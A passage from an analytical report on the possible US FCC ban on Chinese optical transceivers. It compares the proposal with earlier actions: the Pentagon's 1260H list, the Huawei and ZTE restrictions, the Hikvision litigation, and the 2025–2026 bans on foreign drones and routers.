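A ban that covered only 3.2T modules would be much easier for the rivals. Counterpoint's 24 months end in August 2028, and production of 3.2T modules should begin that year. Coherent and Lumentum could prepare for a new product without first replacing modules that data centers already buy in large numbers. But they would still need to solve the same manufacturing problems, and Counterpoint does not say they will have done so by then.

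Lasers may also limit production. LEDinside's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* says the bottleneck has moved from module assembly to indium phosphide, a semiconductor material used in fast lasers. In June 2026 Coherent began an expansion in Texas that should eventually quadruple its capacity for indium phosphide wafers, supported by a $2 billion long-term agreement with Nvidia. China's export controls on the material could slow such projects.

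A US ban would probably worsen the shortage of assembly capacity more than the shortage of lasers. If Innolight lost American orders, it would need fewer lasers from Lumentum and Coherent, which could use the lasers themselves or sell them to other manufacturers, but Innolight's assembly lines would not become available to them in the same way.

### American and Japanese parts in Chinese modules

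The Chinese manufacturers depend on the United States for components as well as customers. Innolight and Eoptolink buy their signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, the two American companies that dominate that market. According to Counterpoint, they buy lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. Coherent and Lumentum therefore supply the companies a ban would hit and also compete with them.

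Innolight's results support this account. Chips usually make up more than half the materials cost of a fast module, and Innolight says the electrical chips for 200G and above come mainly from overseas suppliers. Washington could therefore hurt Chinese manufacturers by restricting chip exports, without banning their modules. But like a broad import ban, that would interrupt supplies to American data centers, and probably sooner, because it would affect existing models.

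Innolight is trying to secure its supply of parts. It signs multi-year agreements with suppliers, and it designs some modules around silicon photonics and others around a different type of laser, so that a shortage of one part is less likely to stop production. It can also mass-produce its own lasers for some long-distance modules. These measures make it less dependent on any one supplier, but it still needs foreign signal processors.

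Counterpoint concludes that a ban would disrupt an interdependent system. This is convincing for the short term, when American chip suppliers could lose orders from Chinese module makers before other module makers were ready to replace those orders. In the longer term, these other makers could place many of the same orders. A Coherent module generally needs a signal processor too, so Marvell could still make money if an American data center switched from Innolight to Coherent.

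### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

In June 2026, before the FCC's draft became public, the Pentagon added Innolight to the Section 1260H list of firms it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish the list annually (DLA Piper, 2026).

In October 2025 Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended adding eight Chinese firms, including the two leading suppliers, Innolight and Eoptolink, to the Pentagon's blacklist in a letter to the congressional defense committees, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. AFP's *Beijing says 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later released a new list but quickly withdrew it without explanation.

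The current list appeared on 8 June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026), it has 188 names, and Feinberg determined that the companies on it met the legal definition. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 new parent companies and 48 new subsidiaries of companies already listed. Innolight joined the list alongside better-known companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

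Innolight rejected the decision two days later. It told investors that it was neither a military company nor part of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. It added that orders, production and supplies were normal, according to 每日经济新闻's *中际旭创：公司被美国国防部列入1260H清单* (2026). Innolight promised to take suitable measures to protect its interests. Companies on the 1260H list can submit evidence to the Pentagon and ask to be removed.

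The listing has little direct effect on commercial data centers. DLA Piper describes it as mainly a disclosure measure, although other agencies may follow with their own restrictions. It does not impose sanctions, stop private investment or add Innolight to the FCC's Covered List. Hyperscalers can still buy Innolight modules for their ordinary business.

A ban on defense procurement from listed companies took effect on 30 June 2026, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). It first covers direct contracts, and restrictions on purchases through third parties follow in June 2027 (B2B News, *Pentagon expands list of Chinese firms with alleged military ties*, 2026). A cloud company with defense contracts therefore has more reason than others to check where it uses Innolight's modules.

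Lobbying has also become harder for Innolight. Since 30 June the Pentagon may not contract with a company that employs a lobbyist who also lobbies for a listed firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). A Washington lobbying firm with defense contractors among its clients would probably turn Innolight away. This leaves Innolight more dependent on its American customers to argue against the FCC's draft.

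Morrison Foerster also warns that companies on the Pentagon's list are more likely to be put on a separate Treasury list, which restricts American investment in their shares. The American fund managers T. Rowe Price and Capital Group still each took more than 5% of Innolight's Hong Kong shares when it listed there seven weeks after the Pentagon's decision.

Eoptolink appears not to be on the June list, although Feinberg recommended adding it. It is not among the additions named in the House Select Committee on China's press release *Moolenaar*, which urged American companies and governments to cut ties with the newly listed firms. The release names only 16 companies, one fewer than the number of new parent companies WilmerHale counted, so it is strong but not conclusive evidence that Eoptolink was left off. The Next Web wrote that Washington had added Eoptolink in October 2025, but it seems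 to have mistaken Feinberg's recommendation for a listing. It is unclear why the two suppliers were treated differently, and the Pentagon could still add Eoptolink later.

### Share prices and statements to investors

Innolight's shares fell on 5 August, the first day of trading in China after the Reuters report. At their lowest that day, they were down 16% according to the South China Morning Post and 14% according to Bloomberg, both cited by The Next Web. The difference may reflect Innolight's separate listings in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Eoptolink's shares also fell. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) puts the total loss at US$19.1 billion.

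Investors apparently did not expect Innolight to lose its American business soon. The United States provides more than 60% of its revenue, so its shares would probably have fallen further if investors had expected a ban on everything it sells there. Some investors were already uneasy about the price. On 30 July, before Reuters published its story, Innolight's new Hong Kong shares were 7.4% below their offer price by midday, according to Bamboo Works' *IPO fundraising leader Zhongji Innolight stumbles in trading debut*.

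Shares in the American competitors Coherent, Lumentum and Marvell rose by 8% to 10%, according to Caixin figures reported by The Next Web, and Applied Optoelectronics also rallied. Lumentum and Marvell also sell parts to the Chinese manufacturers, so investors seem to have expected them to gain more from new orders than they would lose in sales to Innolight and Eoptolink.

The Chinese companies tried to reassure shareholders the same day. Innolight said the FCC had issued no relevant document, and Eoptolink said it was following the situation and could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). TFC, an optical communications company, said it was assessing the possible impact. Innolight's statement was accurate but did not contradict Reuters, which had described an unpublished draft.

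The uncertainty returned on 17 November, when Chinese investors learned of a Reuters report that the measure was still moving forward. Lobbying by American technology companies had led outsiders to doubt that the restrictions would ever take effect, according to 金融界's *重磅突袭，特朗普政府拟推进光收发器进口限制* (2026). The news weakened hopes that they would not, but it didn't include a date for a ban or a list of the products it would cover.

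## Huawei and ZTE: banning named companies and removing their equipment

The FCC's Covered List worked by naming companies until December 2025, when the agency began to list whole classes of foreign-made goods. The most important companies named were Huawei and ZTE, China's two largest makers of telecommunications equipment. Some American carriers had already installed their products when Congress acted, and the government has since spent years and billions of dollars on removing them. Officials cite that experience as a reason to act early on data centers.

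### The two statutes

Congress first restricted the government's own purchases. In December 2017 it barred the Defense Department from using Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, according to the FCC's November 2022 order. In August 2018, section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 extended the restriction to all federal agencies and their contractors, and added three more Chinese manufacturers: Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras, and Hytera, which makes two-way radios. Carriers without federal contracts could still buy from all five companies.

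The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, reached those carriers through their subsidies. It created the Covered List and barred carriers from spending FCC subsidies on anything listed. The national security determination behind each listing must come from one of four sources, which the FCC set out in *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026):

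- an interagency body in the executive branch with national security expertise, such as the Federal Acquisition Security Council
- the Commerce Department, acting under a 2019 executive order on the supply chain for information and communications technology
- Congress itself, through section 889
- an "appropriate national security agency", which means the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency or the FBI

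The act requires a finding of unacceptable risk and also has a test of what the equipment can do, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, summarized in *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024). The equipment must be able to route user traffic or see into it, let someone disrupt a carrier's network remotely, or pose an unacceptable risk in some other way. Because the last option is a catch-all, a transceiver could still be listed even if it cannot analyze traffic or take commands from outside.

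Once a determination exists, an FCC bureau adds the equipment to the Covered List under authority delegated by the commissioners. The Pentagon has named Innolight a Chinese military company, but that does not count as a determination because it concerns the company's military ties and not the risk from its products. However, the Pentagon is one of the five agencies that could make a determination on their own.

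The first Covered List, published in March 2021, took its five equipment manufacturers directly from section 889. At that point, a listing only prevented FCC subsidies from being used to buy their equipment. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to refuse to authorize their equipment as well, and Hikvision and others objected that it had no power to do so. Congress settled the matter that November with the Secure Equipment Act, which ordered the FCC to finish the rule within a year.

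Under the rule it adopted on 11 November 2022, the FCC refuses to authorize any telecommunications or video surveillance equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Telecommunications equipment includes anything that can be used in a broadband network, even consumer devices that exchange data over the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023). The listed companies also cannot self-declare that their products comply with FCC rules, even products outside these two categories.

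The ban extends to subsidiaries and affiliates, and under FCC rules an ownership stake of about 10% can make two companies affiliates. If the FCC listed Innolight by name, the ban would therefore apply to its TeraHop subsidiary and to modules from its factory in Thailand. Cignal AI read the August Reuters story as suggesting a company-based measure. The FCC has more recently listed products by place of production, which is evidence against that reading.

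Opponents of the 2022 rules argued that naming companies made the rules an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people or groups without a trial. The Congressional Research Service thought this would be hard to prove because courts had already rejected similar claims by Huawei and the Russian software company Kaspersky. In both cases, the judges found that the restrictions served security and were not punishment. A listing by place of production is even less open to this objection because it singles out no company.

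### Removing the installed equipment

The 2019 act also created a program, known as "rip and replace", to reimburse carriers for removing, disposing of and replacing listed equipment. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had appropriated only $1.9 billion. The first allocation covered about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Carriers told the FCC that a lack of money, supply delays, labor shortages and bad weather were holding up the work.

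Congress closed the funding gap only in December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025. Carriers with two million or fewer customers when they applied could then receive 100% of their approved estimates. Level 3 Communications, which the FCC had earlier turned down for lack of funds, got about 30%.

The smaller carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish, and most did not. By 15 June they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, the FCC told Congress in *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was up from 13 in the December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the other carriers received extensions after showing that the delay was not their fault. By the end of May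 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the $4.98 billion, which suggests that much of the work or the billing was still to come.

On 4 September 2026 the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the Treasury loan, partly through a June auction of radio spectrum that raised $3.57 billion in winning bids. The equipment removal was still unfinished. A week earlier the FCC (2026) had reminded carriers that their next progress reports were due on 28 September, six and a half years after the act became law.

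### Whether data centers are comparable

Reuters reported in August that China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment had become deeply embedded in the United States. Cignal AI called this argument spurious, partly because it sees no real security risk in transceivers. It also said the scale is completely different. Only about $150 million of Huawei equipment ever went into American networks, it wrote, without giving a source. By contrast, all the hyperscalers use the transceivers that the ban might cover, and the ban would affect roughly half of the world's module manufacturing capacity.

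If the $150 million figure is right, the approved cost of the removal program is about 33 times that amount. The two numbers measure different things, because the program also covers ZTE equipment and pays for new equipment, labor and disposal. But even a small amount of equipment evidently cost a great deal to remove once carriers had built networks around it, which gives the officials an argument for acting before installation.

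Cignal AI's figure is stronger evidence that a transceiver ban would be harder to bear than the Huawei ban. Carriers that gave up Huawei could buy from other manufacturers. CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, told the FCC in 2026 that experience "has demonstrated the availability of alternatives". Nobody has shown that alternatives are available for fast transceivers, and Counterpoint doubts that Western manufacturers could replace the two Chinese leaders within two years.

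Removing the equipment would also be physically easier in data centers. Transceivers plug in, whereas replacing a mobile network means changing radios on towers across a whole region while customers keep using their phones. Data centers would have more trouble finding enough new modules. The existing program reimburses communications providers, so cloud companies would have no obvious claim to compensation. If the government ever wanted them to remove Chinese modules, they would have to pay for it themselves unless Congress created a new program.

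It is already too late to act early on the modules that data centers buy today. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight earned $2.6 billion from data-center optics in the first quarter of 2026, and that US hyperscalers account for more than 60% of its business. That suggests US sales of over $1.5 billion in three months, about ten times Cignal AI's figure for all the Huawei equipment ever deployed in the country. The Huawei precedent better supports a ban limited to 3.2T modules, which no data center depends on yet.

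### Hikvision v. FCC

Hikvision and Dahua challenged the November 2022 order through their US subsidiaries. On 2 April 2024, the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban but threw out one of the definitions the FCC had used to apply it.

The companies first argued that their cameras should never have been on the list, because the 2019 act covers "communications equipment" and cameras do not meet its definition. The court held that Congress had ratified the list by passing the Secure Equipment Act, so it did not decide whether cameras meet the definition. The list was public at the time, the FCC's proposal named both companies, and a House committee memo said the bill would prevent further sales by all five manufacturers. Congress therefore approved the list's contents when it told the FCC to refuse authorization for everything on it, even if the FCC had misread the 2019 act in compiling it.

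That reasoning does not protect later additions to the list. The court said it was ruling only on the list as it stood when Congress passed the 2021 act, and expressed no view on the FCC's authority under the 2019 act. A transceiver supplier could still argue that its products fall outside the 2019 act. Courts are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, though, and this court gave that deference as a further reason for its decision. The supplier would also be wise to sue quickly, because the government maintained that companies have only 60 days to challenge a listing.

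The second argument was about how the listed cameras are used. Section 889 covers equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera only when buyers use it to protect the public, to guard government sites or critical infrastructure, or for another national security purpose. The FCC had refused to authorize telecommunications or video equipment from any of the three companies until it approved that company's plan to keep its products out of those uses. The definition of "critical infrastructure" therefore determined how much of the American market they might be able to sell to.

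The FCC had based its definition on two government lists, one of 16 economic sectors, such as food and agriculture, and one of 55 critical functions, such as supplying water. The court found both lists reasonable to use, but it objected to the FCC counting any system or asset "connected to" a sector or function on them. The companies argued that this could include coffee shops, apartment buildings, used-car lots and dry cleaners. The FCC did not rebut them, and at the hearing it could not name any infrastructure that the definition would exclude. The court called the definition arbitrarily broad and too vague for the companies to write the plans the FCC demanded. It struck down the definition and told the FCC to produce one that fit the statute.

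Hikvision gained little from this because the FCC said it could not approve any plans without a definition. By June 2026 it had approved none, so the three companies still could not get new equipment authorized. The FCC returned to the definition in its July 2026 order on components.

The ruling would matter for transceivers if the government tried to ban them only for certain uses, such as in data centers that support critical infrastructure. The FCC would then need a definition of those uses that suppliers and buyers could apply. It could avoid this problem by banning the modules for all uses.

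### The 2026 ban on older models

The 2022 rules let Huawei and the others keep selling models that the FCC had already approved. The first proposal to end this, under the procedure created in October 2025, was *Seeking Comment on Prohibiting Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications* (2026), dated 27 March and published in the Federal Register on 6 April. It would bar older models of equipment that had been on the list since 2024 or earlier. The FCC expected little economic harm because Commerce Department rules already kept out devices with built-in Kaspersky software, the FCC had approved no new equipment from the 2021 listings for over three years, and carriers had removed much of what they had installed.

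The FCC adopted the ban on 26 June and gave its reasons in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026). It agreed with FDD that the older models are often "functionally identical" to the newer ones it had banned. Most of the opposition came from small dealers in Hikvision cameras, 22 of whom sent comments based on the same template. One, Russell Electric & Security Services, said Hikvision accounted for all its revenue. The FCC accepted that some businesses would lose sales but gave national security more weight, as its procedure requires.

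The ban covers virtually all equipment from Huawei and ZTE. FDD described it as doing the same for the other named companies, but older products from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera remain legal to import for ordinary uses, such as shop security. The FCC also suspended the ban on using these products to guard critical infrastructure until it had redefined that term.

The FCC was much stricter about timing and spare parts. Trade associations for cable and telephone companies asked for a longer transition to allow for existing stock, contracts and goods in transit. The FCC refused, partly because the associations had offered no specific data and partly because a delay would encourage importers to flood the market. It made the ban effective ten days after publication in the Federal Register, on 16 July according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC*. The FCC also rejected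 Hytera's request to exempt spare parts and replacements, saying this "would defeat the entire purpose of this prohibition."

That refusal suggests a risk to data centers. If the FCC listed Chinese transceivers and later barred older models too, operators could keep the modules they had but might be unable to import spares. They would get some notice, because a ban on older models, unlike a new listing, requires a public proposal and at least 30 days for comments. The first such ban took three months from proposal to decision.

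The FCC would also find it harder to justify such a step for transceivers. In June it relied on the availability of replacements for the banned equipment, and its opponents had little economic data. Hyperscalers could show in detail how many modules they need and how few other suppliers can make. This might persuade the FCC to allow a longer transition, although the procedure still requires it to give "particular weight" to the national security determination.

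A court may strike down the procedure. Hikvision sued in December 2025, arguing that the FCC had exceeded its authority and was retroactively restricting lawful authorizations, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration proposes expanding Chinese tech gear crackdown*. The case was still pending before the D.C. Circuit when the FCC announced the June ban. If Hikvision won, approved transceivers would be safer to buy, but the FCC could still refuse to authorize new ones.

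### Data centers run by Chinese carriers

The Covered List also names providers of communications services, including the state-owned carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. In 2019 the FCC refused China Mobile's American subsidiary permission to carry international traffic. In 2021 and 2022 it revoked the operating authority of the American arms of China Telecom and China Unicom, and of two smaller companies, Pacific Networks and ComNet. The FCC found that the Chinese government could use these companies' access to monitor, disrupt or misroute American communications. It also found that China Telecom's American network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months at a time and sometimes including US government traffic. The misrouting may not have been deliberate, but no one has published evidence this concrete about transceivers.

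These decisions left gaps. Since 1999, any domestic carrier has been able to operate between states under a blanket authorization, without applying to the FCC. The revocations did not take this authorization away from the companies' affiliates and subsidiaries. The licensing rules also do not generally cover services based on internet technology. A carrier that has lost its license may therefore still be able to run a data center or a point of presence (a site where networks connect).

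On 30 April 2026 the FCC proposed to exclude everyone named on the Covered List from the blanket authorization. It also asked whether to prohibit American carriers from connecting with data centers and points of presence that listed companies own or operate. These facilities could stay open, but they would be of little use to American customers if they could not exchange traffic with American networks. The FCC asked what such a ban would cost and whether to exempt particular sites. The ban on connections is at an earlier stage than the rest, and the FCC (2026) said in its announcement that it was "considering" it.

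The restriction on Chinese carriers would depend on who runs a data center, while the transceiver draft concerns parts inside data centers run by American companies. The two could become connected, because the FCC asked in its April document whether carriers should also have to stop connecting with any company that installs Covered List equipment after that equipment is listed. If the FCC adopted that rule and then listed transceivers, a data center operator that kept installing them could lose its connections to American carriers. This might apply even to older models that were still legal to import, because the FCC also treats previously authorized models of listed equipment as covered.

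## Foreign-made drones, December 2025: the first ban by place of production

On 22 December 2025 the FCC stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made drones, whichever company made them. This was the first ban by place of production, so it provides the longest record of what suppliers and buyers could expect if the FCC lists transceivers in the same way.

### From determination to ban

Congress had asked only for a decision on two Chinese drone manufacturers, DJI and Autel. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 gave the government until 23 December 2025 to decide whether their equipment posed an unacceptable risk. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 to invite an investigation. It never received a response, according to DJI's *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a filing in its later lawsuit.

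Two days before the deadline, an interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination covering all foreign-made drones and their "critical components", as well as DJI's and Autel's equipment. The next day, an FCC bureau added everything in the determination to the Covered List, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). The ban on new authorizations took effect immediately.

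The interagency body gave both security and industrial reasons. It warned that foreign drones could film sensitive sites, send data abroad or stop working after a hostile software update, and noted that the United States was about to host the World Cup and the Olympics. It also argued that the country needed its own drone factories in peace and war, and so had to stop importing new foreign models. Its published evidence consists largely of government guidance, news reports and presidential orders. DJI complains that the body did not analyze any of DJI's products.

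The industrial argument matters more for transceivers, because officials can make it without showing that any device is dangerous. American data centers clearly depend on foreign factories, and officials could cite that dependence as a security risk in itself, as they did for drones.

The entry for critical components covers radios, flight controllers, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors, along with their software, and the body left the list open to further parts. A similar entry for transceivers could include lasers and signal processors, which would also hurt any American module makers that rely on foreign parts such as Mitsubishi Electric's lasers.

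### Why the commissioners did not vote

The bureau made the drone listing under its delegated authority, without a vote by the FCC's commissioners or a request for public comment. It reasoned that the law required the listing once it had a valid determination.

In an ordinary FCC rulemaking, importers and buyers can explain what the rule would cost them and where its wording is flawed. The FCC has no power to weigh those costs in a listing, so companies have to persuade the White House and the security agencies before the FCC receives the determination. That helps explain why Microsoft and others took their objections on transceivers to the White House.

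### Listing a place instead of a company

The bureau wrote that most of the drone entry identified equipment "by place of production, not by entity", so that part would not trigger the extra rules for named companies and their affiliates. A French drone manufacturer, for example, could still self-declare that its other electronics comply.

The law firm Pillsbury points out that the ban also covers drones that US-owned companies make abroad. A similar ban on transceivers would block new models that Coherent, a US company, made outside the United States.

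The list covers DJI and Autel both by place of production and by name. Because the entry also names their communications and video surveillance equipment, they could not avoid the ban by opening an American factory.

In January 2026 the FCC also revoked authorizations that the two companies had obtained shortly before the listing, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. DJI says that it lost 14, all granted within the previous 30 days, and that nine of them were for products other than drones. The FCC did not announce which devices had lost authorization. A transceiver supplier that hurried to get new models approved before a ban might therefore lose those approvals, particularly if the FCC listed it by name.

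### What "foreign-produced" means

The December determination did not define "produced in a foreign country". On 7 January 2026, the Pentagon provided a workable test by exempting drones and components that qualify as "domestic end products" under the Buy American rules for federal purchasing. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) put the exemption into effect the same day. Morrison Foerster applies the test to all the place-of-production listings, treating a product as foreign-produced unless it is a domestic end product.

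To qualify, a company must manufacture the product in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of the product's total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A product designed in the United States but made abroad does not qualify. Under the purchasing rules, the 65% is a share of component costs, which exclude wages for final assembly, although the Pentagon and Morrison Foerster both describe it as a share of the finished product's cost.

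As an illustration, suppose that a company assembles a drone in Ohio from parts that cost $1,000. All the figures are invented.

| Component | Cost | Where it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and sensors | $300 | United States |
| Flight controller and navigation | $250 | United States |
| Radio | $150 | United States |
| Battery | $130 | Abroad |
| Motors | $120 | Abroad |
| Frame | $50 | Abroad |

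The American parts cost $700, or 70% of the total, so the drone passes today but would fail in 2029. Buying the frame from an American supplier would raise the share to 75%, which is still too low because the share must exceed 75%. Buying American motors instead would raise the share to 82%. If the company moved final assembly to Mexico, the drone would fail immediately, whatever its share of American parts.

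Chips usually make up more than half the materials cost of a fast transceiver, so one with only foreign-made chips would fail this test even if an American company assembled it in Texas. American suppliers might therefore need exemptions too.

Federal purchasing rules generally waive the component test for commercial goods sold off the shelf, and Morrison Foerster includes such goods in its definition. On that reading, many transceivers manufactured in the United States would count as domestic, wherever their parts came from. But in its January explanation, the Pentagon required 65% domestic components and did not mention this exception, so manufacturers cannot safely rely on it.

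### Conditional approval

A company whose product fails the test can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval. According to Morrison Foerster, the Pentagon considers whether the product is a security risk or makes the supply chain more fragile, and whether the applicant is committed to manufacturing in the United States.

Applicants must identify everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, give the nationality and residence of its directors and senior executives, and disclose any foreign government ownership, influence or financing. They must also submit a detailed parts list with each part's country of origin, explain why they manufacture abroad, and say who owns the intellectual property and who controls software updates. They must disclose any part for which they depend on a single supplier.

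The manufacturing plan must include dates and committed spending for the next one to five years. The company must appoint someone to carry it out and send the government quarterly updates. If the company knowingly breaks the terms or materially misrepresents information, it loses the approval and can never apply again.

These conditions go well beyond a security check. A manufacturer could prove its drone is safe and still be rejected for having no plan for an American factory. Innolight would have a further problem, because the Pentagon, which has named it a Chinese military company, could be the department judging its application.

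The first approvals for drones and drone equipment came in March 2026, twelve weeks after the listing. By 21 July, 15 companies had received them, including European manufacturers such as Verity of Switzerland and ABZ Innovation of Hungary, according to an FCC notice (2026). At first the approvals were due to expire at the end of 2026, which gave companies little time to recover the cost of a new factory. In July the Pentagon removed the expiry date for drone approvals. They now last as long as the company keeps to its manufacturing plan and the product passes updated vetting.

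### The corrections

The December listing covered products that the government did not want to ban, and the Pentagon began exempting them within 16 days. Its January exemptions included drones and components on the Blue UAS list, which names products that the Pentagon has tested and cleared for government use. The original ban had therefore covered new foreign-made equipment that the military considered secure.

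Even so, the Pentagon made both January exemptions temporary. It argued that relying on any foreign country for critical parts weakens the American drone industry, and it told manufacturers to expect the domestic content requirement to rise. In July it extended both exemptions by a year, to 1 January 2028. A transceiver that passed every security test might likewise receive only a temporary exemption.

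Toy drones remained on the list, officially treated as an unacceptable risk to national security, for almost six months. On 15 June 2026 the FCC (2026) removed them after the Pentagon found that they lacked the range, sensors and connectivity to be dangerous. To count as a toy, a drone must weigh no more than 150 grams, fly for no more than ten minutes and stay within 100 meters of its operator. It cannot have a camera, a microphone, satellite navigation or an internet connection.

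A public comment period would probably have revealed both problems before the ban took effect. The first version of a transceiver ban could contain similar mistakes, and companies might wait weeks or months for corrections. The toy exemption also shows that the Pentagon is willing to define a ban's scope by technical capability, as a 3.2-terabit threshold for transceivers would.

### DJI's challenge

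DJI asked the FCC to reconsider the listing on 21 January 2026. On 20 February, the sixtieth day after the listing, it also petitioned the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California. In that petition, DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its statutory authority, ignored required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and due process.

DJI has a plausible complaint about the determination. Congress called for a decision by "an appropriate national security agency", but an interagency body issued the determination, and DJI says no agency specifically investigated its products. The FCC answers that several qualified agencies took part in the body and agreed with its findings, and that the body expressly included DJI's equipment in the determination.

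The court may never rule on these questions. On 6 March the government asked it to dismiss the case as premature, in the FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The government argued that the listing was not final while DJI's request for reconsideration was pending. It also cited a law that requires companies to appeal a staff decision to the full Commission before going to court. Autel has filed such an appeal and has not sued.

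DJI replied that the ban should count as final because it took effect immediately. It also argued that the statutes require "the Commission" to update the list, so either the bureau was acting for the Commission and a court can review its decision, or the bureau had no power to make the listing. The company asked the court to pause the case for six months instead of dismissing it.

The FCC has no deadline for deciding DJI's request, which is the strongest practical objection to the government's position. The agency took nearly three years to reject a similar request from China Unicom, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). A company could lose most of its American business in that time without a court considering whether the ban was lawful.

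The precedents favor the government, though. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) dismissed challenges to a decision by another FCC bureau because the full Commission had not yet reviewed it. The court also declined to make the FCC act after a three-month delay, partly because another court's injunction already protected the challengers' interests. DJI has no such protection, and the decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

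A transceiver supplier would face the same dilemma. It might miss the deadline to sue if it waited for the FCC, but a court might dismiss its case if it sued at once. It would probably have to pursue both routes, as DJI did, and the ban would remain in force in the meantime.

DJI has had more success in a separate case over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. On 14 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit told a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the list (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The lower court had relied only on unclassified evidence, and the appeals court found no public explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The ruling does not affect the FCC's ban, but it could help Innolight if Innolight challenges its own listing.

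### Effects on supply and production

DJI estimates that the ban could cost it about $1.56 billion in 2026. Of this, $700 million would come from the 14 revoked authorizations and $860 million from 25 new products it had planned to launch. DJI made these projections to persuade a court that the harm was serious. They still suggest that a ban on new models can be expensive within a year in an industry that replaces its products quickly, as the transceiver industry does.

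There is little public evidence of the ban's effect on drone prices. Any increase would probably be gradual, since shops can still sell most older models. That may change, because on 17 July 2026 the FCC proposed ending imports and sales of previously authorized drones and video equipment from nine companies, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026).

The best available figures on American production mostly predate the listing. Eric Ringer, the founder of a company that writes software for American drone makers, told AgFunderNews that the market share of US-made drones nearly quadrupled in 2025 (*DJI appeal sets stage for legal showdown*, an article about agricultural drones). He attributed the increase mainly to a sudden drop in DJI imports, not to American drones becoming more competitive. The companies that gained most were XAG and EAVision, which are also Chinese.

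This is a good argument for listing a place of production if the aim is to reduce dependence on China. A ban on Innolight alone could similarly send orders to Eoptolink or a smaller Chinese supplier. But a ban on all foreign production also restricts the manufacturers in allied countries that could replace the Chinese suppliers, so supply depends on how quickly the government grants exemptions.

It is too early to tell whether the approvals will bring factories to the United States. The FCC has not published the applications or the companies' manufacturing commitments, Wiley noted in March, so outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping its promises.

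## Routers, power inverters and robots, 2026

In March 2026, three months after the drone listing, the FCC stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made home routers. Routers are the closest precedent for transceivers, because both carry network traffic and the United States depends on foreign factories for both. In July the FCC added power inverters and mobile robots, and within weeks it had to rewrite the inverter entry.

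### The determination on routers

An interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC its determination on 20 March. Three days later the FCC (2026) listed all routers "produced in a foreign country", except those with conditional approval. The ban on new models took effect immediately.

The body based its finding on both US dependence on foreign routers and the risk of hacking. It wrote that the country "can no longer depend on foreign nations for router manufacturing", an argument that would apply even if every foreign router were secure. It also warned that attackers could use foreign routers to disrupt critical infrastructure, and cited three hacking campaigns linked to China (Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon). Their targets included American communications, energy, transportation and water systems.

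In these campaigns, the attackers broke into poorly protected routers and similar devices and used them as hidden footholds, according to *Firewall Up* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. They also joined the devices into botnets, networks of hijacked machines that attackers control remotely and can hide behind. The interagency body also cited a campaign that Microsoft reported in October 2024, in which attackers took over foreign-made routers through a software flaw and used them to guess Microsoft customers' passwords.

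The listing covers only consumer-grade routers, which the body defined as devices that are intended mainly for homes and that customers can install themselves. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) points out that it excludes the professional equipment used by companies and carriers. That exclusion fits poorly with the evidence. The body wrote that Salt Typhoon had gained long-term access to networks through compromised routers, and Salt Typhoon's targets included telecommunications and military networks, which rely heavily on professional equipment. The listing also doesn't cover the routers and switches in data centers, so a transceiver ban would be the first place-of-production listing aimed at data-center networks.

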